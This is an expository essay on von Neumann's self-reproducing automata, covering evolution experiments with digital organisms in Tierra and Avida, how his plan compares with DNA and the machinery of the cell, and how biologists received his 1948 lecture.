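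But a path from simple to complicated machines may exist without evolution ever taking it. McMullin and colleagues point out that evolution cannot follow the path if selection favours simple machines over their slightly more complicated neighbours. McMullin had already been pessimistic in his doctoral thesis, *Artificial Knowledge* (1992), where he concluded that no computational system had yet shown substantial growth of knowledge through Darwinian evolution. He thought the remedy might be to combine the ability to evolve with organisms' ability to produce and maintain themselves. He also tested John Holland's "α-universes", a proposal for how lifelike systems might arise spontaneously, with largely negative results.

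### Von Neumann's plan in digital organisms

McMullin and his students later implemented von Neumann's plan in two artificial worlds, Tierra and Avida, whose organisms are small computer programs. In Avida, each program occupies a node in a grid and reproduces by overwriting the memory of a neighbouring node. Copying is deliberately unreliable, so mutants appear and compete for space. In both worlds, the standard organisms carry no separate description and copy their own code instead.

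Von Neumann's reasons for using a description hardly apply here, because a program can read any memory location without disturbing it. Self-copying programs also have unlimited heredity, so paths to more complicated programs exist even without a description. McMullin and colleagues suggested that using a description might have another advantage, because the description also specifies the constructor that decodes it, so the code itself can evolve. A different code would change which new bodies are a single mutation away, and so might open paths that were previously closed.

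McMullin and colleagues therefore disagreed with von Neumann's claim that every mutation in the description of the constructor leads to sterile offspring, and an early experiment in Tierra supports their view. The ancestor program in that experiment translated its description with a lookup table, which the description also specified. Some descendants had altered tables and still bred true. When the experimenters put the description of one such descendant into the ancestor's body, the ancestor could not rebuild the descendant, so the code had changed. However, they did not expect such a simple code to have much effect on evolution.

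Hasegawa (2015), in *On the Evolution of Genotype-Phenotype Mapping*, describes the Avida version of the plan, an organism of 644 instructions and data words, compared with 15 in Avida's standard self-copier. Half of the 644 are the working program and half are the description. The organism needs 52,218 steps to reproduce, and it uses roughly the first 41,000 for decoding. With mutation switched off, it reproduced exactly as planned.

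McMullin and Hasegawa report in *Von Neumann Redux* that, with mutation switched on, the plan didn't last and the population consistently degenerated into organisms that copy themselves directly. Such organisms skip decoding at no disadvantage in this world, so they spread, and the change is practically irreversible. McMullin and Hasegawa were surprised that a single mutation could turn one kind of organism into the other, though not that self-copiers won once they had appeared. Hasegawa later examined the mutants systematically and found that most were infertile and that none showed any elaboration of the code.

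This result counts against the idea that growth becomes explosive above a certain size, because the organism implemented von Neumann's plan and its descendants became simpler while still reproducing well. The result is weaker evidence about physical machines, since Avida makes self-copying extremely easy. A machine in the reservoir has no single instruction that copies a part of its body, and Marletto's argument gives a reason to expect direct copying to accumulate errors there.

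Baugh (2015), in *Implementing von Neumann's architecture for machine self reproduction*, found the same decline into self-copying in the Tierra experiments. He also found "pathological constructors", which produce offspring that don't work, sometimes so fast that they displace the whole population.

In another set of runs the plan survived, but the constructor became less general. Baugh and McMullin (2013), in *Evolution of Genotype-Phenotype mapping in a von Neumann Self-reproduction*, gave their organism a table of 64 instructions, of which it needed only 28 to reproduce. Over about 250,000 generations, all 36 unneeded instructions disappeared from the table. A parent can write only the instructions in its own table, so once one is missing, its offspring can't normally get it back. Baugh and McMullin thought the change might make the organisms more robust, because several codes now stand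 for the same instruction, but they had not tested this. The constructor can no longer build anything that uses the lost instructions. McMullin's explanation of growth depends on this generality, which was lost in these runs because selection did not favor keeping it.

### Replicators that arise by chance

The experiments in Dublin began with designed organisms. If the threshold were in the millions, anything capable of growth would be very unlikely to start by chance, so it matters how small a spontaneous replicator can be and whether it can then evolve.

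*Does self-replication imply evolvability?* (2015) examines 170 replicators found in a search of billions of random Avida programs. Most could evolve further, but some could not. *Evolvability Tradeoffs in Emergent Digital Replicators* (2015) reports that one class of replicators was better at improving existing traits and another at acquiring new ones. A program that can copy itself therefore can't always evolve further, even among programs of the same length, and the difference lies in how the copying works. This is hard to reconcile with a threshold that depends only on the number of parts.

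In Avida, a special instruction does much of the copying. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues used more primitive instructions in *Computational Life* (2024). They filled a pool with 131,072 random programs of 64 bytes each, in a language with about ten simple instructions. At each step they joined two programs end to end, ran the combined program, which could rewrite itself, and then split it in two. They set no goal and rewarded nothing. Self-replicating programs took over the pool within 16,000 rounds in about 40 per cent of the runs, and replicators could arise even with random mutation switched off. None arose in a language with a single instruction, although the researchers could write replicators for it by hand. They suspected that the shortest replicator in that language was too long to arise by chance.

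These programs copy their own code directly, with no separate constructor or decoding, so they show how easily copying can begin, but they don't show that von Neumann's plan can arise in the same way. Agüera y Arcas goes further in *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), arguing that the replicators in the pool form when smaller fragments that copy imperfectly join together, and that such mergers are a main source of complexity in evolution generally. If he is right, complexity can begin to grow long before a machine exists that can build whatever is described to it. But his programs can never exceed 64 bytes, so the experiment cannot show how far this growth would go.

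## In what sense the plan anticipated the role of DNA

Cells store a description in their DNA, which some molecules copy and others carry out. Von Neumann publicly described such an arrangement four and a half years before James Watson and Francis Crick published the double helix, and McMullin and colleagues call his designs "strikingly prescient". He has a good claim to having stated the logic before biologists did, but he predicted much less about DNA itself and seems to have had no influence on its discovery.

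### What von Neumann said about genes

In Pasadena, von Neumann compared computers with the nervous system at length, but spent only a few paragraphs on genes and heredity. He thought the description functions roughly as a gene, and that the copier, B, performs "the fundamental act of reproduction", the duplication of the genetic material. He also compared a machine that makes a by-product, F, with a typical gene, which he thought reproduced itself and made specific enzymes or stimulated their production. This view of genes was up to date, as George Beadle and Edward Tatum had linked genes to particular enzymes in 1941.

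Von Neumann then explained that the comparison with genes is inexact, because a gene probably doesn't contain a complete description of what it helps to build, only "general pointers, general cues". His own scheme ignored this simplification, which he thought had to be studied before anyone could really understand the natural process.

Von Neumann didn't mention DNA. In 1944 Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty had reported that DNA from one strain of pneumonia bacteria could permanently change another strain, which suggested that genes consist of DNA. Al-Hashimi (2023) writes in *Turing, von Neumann, and the computational architecture of biological machines* that DNA was the leading candidate for the genetic material by 1948. But many biologists still expected genes to be proteins, and some who heard of Avery's result did nothing with it. Why Evolution Is True's *Happy birthday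 Max Delbruck* (2016) recounts that Max Delbrück, who studied the viruses that infect bacteria, saw a letter from Avery about the work in 1943 and ignored it. Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase strengthened the case for DNA in 1952, when they found that such a virus injects mainly its DNA into a bacterium. A year later, Watson and Crick's double helix showed how DNA might be copied, because each strand's sequence determines the other's.

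The lecture contains nothing like this idea of paired strands. Von Neumann assumed that a copying machine was possible and said little about how it would work. He was right about the division of roles. Organisms carry a description and copy it without interpreting it, and it includes a description of the machinery that reads it. But he offered the comparison with organisms as an analogy, and his derivation couldn't have supported a prediction about them because it shows only that a description is enough for reproduction. Marletto's argument that accurate reproduction requires a description came more than sixty years later.

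Al-Hashimi gives von Neumann more credit, saying he explained that every organism carries a description of itself because instructions can be copied more faithfully than the organism can. Von Neumann did give a similar reason in his 1952–53 manuscript, where he noted that a passive chain doesn't change when the copier probes it. That is a good reason for a designer to use a description, but showing that organisms have DNA for the same reason would also require evidence about how heredity evolved.

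### Schrödinger's code-script

The best case for von Neumann's foresight comes from Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist who shared a Nobel Prize in 2002. In interviews recorded in 1994, he compared the lecture with *What Is Life?* (1944), a book by the physicist Erwin Schrödinger. Schrödinger had called the structure of the chromosomes a "code-script" from which an all-knowing mind could tell whether an egg would become a black cock, a fly or a woman. Brenner points out in *Schrödinger's belief in calculating an organism from chromosomes* that Schrödinger also wrote that the chromosomes bring about the development they foreshadow, and so are "architect's plan and builder's craft in one".

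Brenner, in *Schrödinger wrong, von Neumann right*, calls it a fundamental error to think that chromosomes contain the means of carrying out their own instructions. They contain only a description of those means, which something else has to read. Likewise, in von Neumann's plan, the chain φ(M) describes the constructor, A, but can't build anything until a working A reads it.

Brenner is right about modern cells. A chromosome alone in a dish of nutrients does nothing, even though it carries the genes for the cell's copying and building machinery. But Brenner, not von Neumann, applied this distinction to chromosomes. Von Neumann's proof was about machines, and he doubted that genes hold a complete description of anything.

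Part of the logic was also older than the lecture. In *Theoreticians as Professional Outsiders*, the historian Ehud Lamm describes how the geneticist H. J. Muller observed in 1922 that genes can still reproduce after any number of mutations. This suggests that the way a gene is copied does not depend on what the gene does. Muller considered whether the surrounding cell contains a general-purpose copier, which he compared to a mimeograph, an office duplicating machine. He eventually rejected the idea as an account of the origin of life because he thought such an early division of labour made no evolutionary sense. Muller's mimeograph is essentially von Neumann's B. Von Neumann added a general constructor and showed that a single chain can serve both units and also describe them.

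### The parts of the plan and the parts of a cell

We can now match the plan with a cell part by part, though some of the matches are much closer than others.

| Von Neumann's plan | Nearest match in a cell | Main difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Description, φ(M) | DNA | DNA specifies molecules and when to make them, not the layout of the whole cell |
| Copier, B | DNA polymerase and the other replication enzymes | Each new double helix keeps one old strand |
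| Constructor, A | RNA polymerase, which transcribes DNA into RNA, and ribosomes, which translate RNA into protein | Ribosomes make only proteins, which mostly fold by themselves |
| Controller, C | Regulation of the cell cycle | A cell goes on making proteins while it copies its DNA |
| By-product, F | Products that the cell can reproduce without | No sharp line separates these from the rest |

The copier is the closest match. Al-Hashimi describes DNA polymerase as a machine with a few states. While the enzyme is open, a loose nucleotide, one of the four "letters" of DNA, drifts in and pairs with the next letter on the old strand. A correct pair has a rectangular shape, which lets the enzyme close, join the new letter to the growing strand, reopen and move one place along. An incorrect pair is irregular, so the enzyme closes only partway and reopens, until the wrong letter falls out.

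The enzyme that copies DNA tests only the shape of one pair of letters at a time, so it copies a vital gene, a damaged gene and a meaningless sequence in the same way. Von Neumann required this of B, the automaton that copies the instructions. The enzyme makes about one mistake in 100,000 letters before proofreading. In rare cases, a hydrogen atom shifts within the letter G, which then fits opposite T as if it were an A.

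The ribosome resembles the constructor because it can make practically any protein, including the proteins in ribosomes, if it receives the right RNA. It reads the RNA three letters at a time and adds one amino acid for each triplet, such as arginine for CGA. The genetic code is the table that links triplets to amino acids. In von Neumann's terms, this table belongs with the constructor because it determines how the constructor reads the description, although people often call DNA itself the genetic code.

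However, von Neumann's A puts every part of the new machine in its place, while a ribosome only strings amino acids together. The chains mostly fold by themselves. Many then assemble into larger structures or, as enzymes, make the fats and sugars that ribosomes can't. Physics and chemistry thus do much of the construction that A would have to do in the reservoir.

DNA is only a few per cent of a bacterium's dry mass, whereas von Neumann expected the description to be even larger than the machine it describes. DNA can be this compact partly because a cell needs just one description of a protein to make thousands of copies of it, and because the description doesn't have to say how the protein folds.

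### Where the match fails

Von Neumann's parent machine builds an empty machine, puts a description into it and releases it, whereas a cell grows, roughly doubles its contents and divides. Each daughter cell therefore starts with membranes, enzymes and ribosomes that already work. New membrane forms by adding to old membrane, and new ribosomes contain proteins that only existing ribosomes can make.

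Inheritance therefore includes much more than DNA. This counts against the view that DNA is the whole of heredity, but it supports Brenner's criticism of Schrödinger. If DNA held the means of carrying out its own instructions, a cell could pass on DNA alone.

*Bacteria as computers making computers* suggests a subtler difference. In the abstract, program and machine must be separate, but in a real cell they need to be linked somehow, which raises the question of whether the organisation of the chromosome contains some image of the cell. Von Neumann's chain doesn't need to resemble the machine in this way, because any code that A can read is enough.

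The match is weakest for the bodies of animals. DNA can't show where everything goes in a human body, as a blueprint would. Von Neumann put the number of human cells at 10^15 or 10^16. Current estimates are lower, around 30 trillion, but the human genome has only about 3 billion letters, so there are some 10,000 cells for every letter. The genome must work through rules that many cells follow in different circumstances, which is close to what von Neumann meant by general cues. Lamm regrets that von Neumann's warning didn't stop biologists from adopting the metaphor of a genetic program.

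The argument over such metaphors continues. *A new language for a new biology?* (Nerlich, 2024) reviews *How Life Works*, in which the science writer Philip Ball criticises many of the old ones. Nerlich was alarmed at first, because words such as code, blueprint and recipe had helped biologists to think. Von Neumann's plan gives some reason to prefer "recipe" to "blueprint", since he thought the chain should at first list construction steps rather than the arrangement of parts.

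### Whether cells are von Neumann machines

Brenner later argued that living things are the best examples of Turing's and von Neumann's machines. František Baluška and Guenther Witzany replied in *EMBO Reports* in 2012 that the machine metaphor is out of date. In *At the dawn of a new revolution in life sciences* (2013), they added that living cells, unlike Turing's and von Neumann's machines, really can reproduce themselves. They also argued that life involves more than digital information in DNA, because RNA that doesn't code for proteins and epigenetic changes, which alter the activity of genes without changing their sequence, help to control what a cell does.

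*Self-empowerment of life through RNA networks, cells and viruses* restates the case, arguing that nobody has ever built a self-reproducing machine of this kind and that this is evidence against the model. It adds that the languages that control machines are formal, so syntax fixes meaning regardless of context, while a gene's effect depends heavily on context.

The first of these arguments is weak. Engineers' failure to build such a machine shows that the task is hard, but it is little evidence about whether cells are organised in this way. If cells are von Neumann machines, then many such machines exist, and excluding cells from the count assumes that they are not.

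The argument from context is better, but it does not address Brenner's main point. An automaton's next action depends on its internal state as well as its input, so the same symbol can have different effects at different times. In McMullin's Tierra experiment, the same description gave different results when different constructors read it. Al-Hashimi fits epigenetic marks into a mechanical picture by treating them as a second memory, which allows liver cells and brain cells to differ although they have the same DNA.

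The reply therefore refutes the claim that a DNA sequence determines an organism by itself, but not the claim that cells keep a description separate from the machinery that carries it out. If the meaning of a gene depends on the rest of the cell, that is one more reason to separate the description from the machinery. Noema's *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)* argues that people who deny that living things are machines rarely say what they mean by "machine". Von Neumann did define "automaton", and his definition was broad enough to include organisms.

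Agüera y Arcas takes the opposite view to Baluška and Witzany. In *Is Life a Form of Computation?*, published in Nautilus and adapted from his 2025 book, he says it is "literally the case" that DNA is a program. He accepts that cells differ from ordinary computers. A human body has some 300 quintillion ribosomes working at once, and thermal motion makes each of their steps random and reversible, with only a slight bias in one direction. He still considers this computing, because many kinds of device can compute the same things.

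The word "program" seems fair for translation, since the ribosome follows a table of rules. But describing life as a program leaves out the ability to produce other machines, which von Neumann had found missing from Turing's machines. A computer could simulate a cell perfectly without producing a real cell.

### How biologists received the lecture

Von Neumann was interested in biology before the lecture. In a November 1946 letter to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, which Lamm quotes, he despaired of understanding the brain with the tools of neurology. He compared it to studying an early computer with no instrument smaller than two feet across and no method gentler than a fire hose. He proposed studying viruses instead, because they reproduce and are simpler than cells. Viruses fit his later plan poorly, because a virus carries a description but depends on its host to build from it.

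Most of the Pasadena audience studied the brain and behaviour. In the printed discussion they asked about errors, precision and memory, and Warren McCulloch asked whether a damaged machine could repair itself, but none of them discussed self-reproduction.

In Web of Stories' *John von Neumann and the history of DNA and self-replication*, Brenner recalls finding the published lecture by accident in the symposium volume, which he had got hold of because he was interested in the brain. He calls the lecture a famous paper "which no one has ever read". He admired its logic but didn't connect it with DNA until he saw the double helix. He says that someone who knew only the published literature would conclude that Watson and Crick had depended on von Neumann, though neither side knew of the other's work. In Web of Stories' *Automata akin to living cells*, he dates his reading to early 1952 and says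 that the lecture had no impact at all, which he attributes to the cultural distance between biologists and mathematicians.

These are memories from some forty years later, and at least one detail is wrong. Brenner dates a paper by Delbrück and the chemist Linus Pauling on how complementary molecules fit together to about 1949, but it appeared in *Science* in 1940. The earlier date strengthens his complaint that Pauling failed to put the pieces together, since Pauling had worked on complementary molecules eight years before the symposium. Molecular complementarity is also closer to the double helix than anything in von Neumann's lecture.

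Brenner says that Pauling was at the symposium. Al-Hashimi agrees, calls him one of the organisers, and adds that Pauling never referred to von Neumann's work. Pauling doesn't speak in the discussion printed after the lecture. He also isn't named in a photograph of the participants in Al-Hashimi's article, but neither is McCulloch, who certainly spoke, so his absence there proves little. Even if Pauling attended the symposium, he may have missed this lecture.

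Letters from 1955 are better evidence, and they support Brenner on the main point. On 10 March, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg (1955), who would win a Nobel Prize in 1958, wrote that he had heard from friends, including the biologist Sol Spiegelman, that von Neumann had worked on the minimum information needed for self-reproduction. He asked whether any of this work had been published. The lecture had been in print for four years, but Lederberg apparently didn't know of it. Von Neumann (1955) replied that his methods would not be "particularly surprising to a geneticist". He did not claim to have anticipated the double helix, which had been published almost two years earlier.

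"No impact at all" is slightly too strong, because Lamm reports that the plan inspired the wooden blocks of Lionel Penrose, a geneticist. The neurophysiologist John Eccles, reviewing the symposium volume in 1954, called the section on reproduction a "mere caricature" because it assumes a supervising genius who designs the automata and gives them their first instructions. This objection is fair if the question is how life began, but von Neumann was asking how an existing machine can make another.

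Lederberg himself raised a more searching objection in a draft paper, where he suggested that the model might beg the question because its organised parts already contain information. Von Neumann disagreed in a letter of 8 August 1955, arguing that the surroundings are fixed before anyone chooses which automaton to build. For any choice, he argued, one can specify a second automaton that reproduces itself and also builds the chosen one. The information about the chosen automaton therefore can't be in the surroundings and must be in the second automaton.

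Lederberg answered two days later that any model someone could build would still have considerable information in its available parts. Both points seem correct. Von Neumann showed that the surroundings can't contain the plan of a particular automaton, but not how much of the general ability to build comes from the parts. He had himself warned at Illinois that overly capable parts would make the problem trivial. This was the practical difficulty for geneticists because, as Lederberg pointed out, when a particle fails to reproduce outside a cell, an experimenter can't easily tell whether it lacks instructions or materials.
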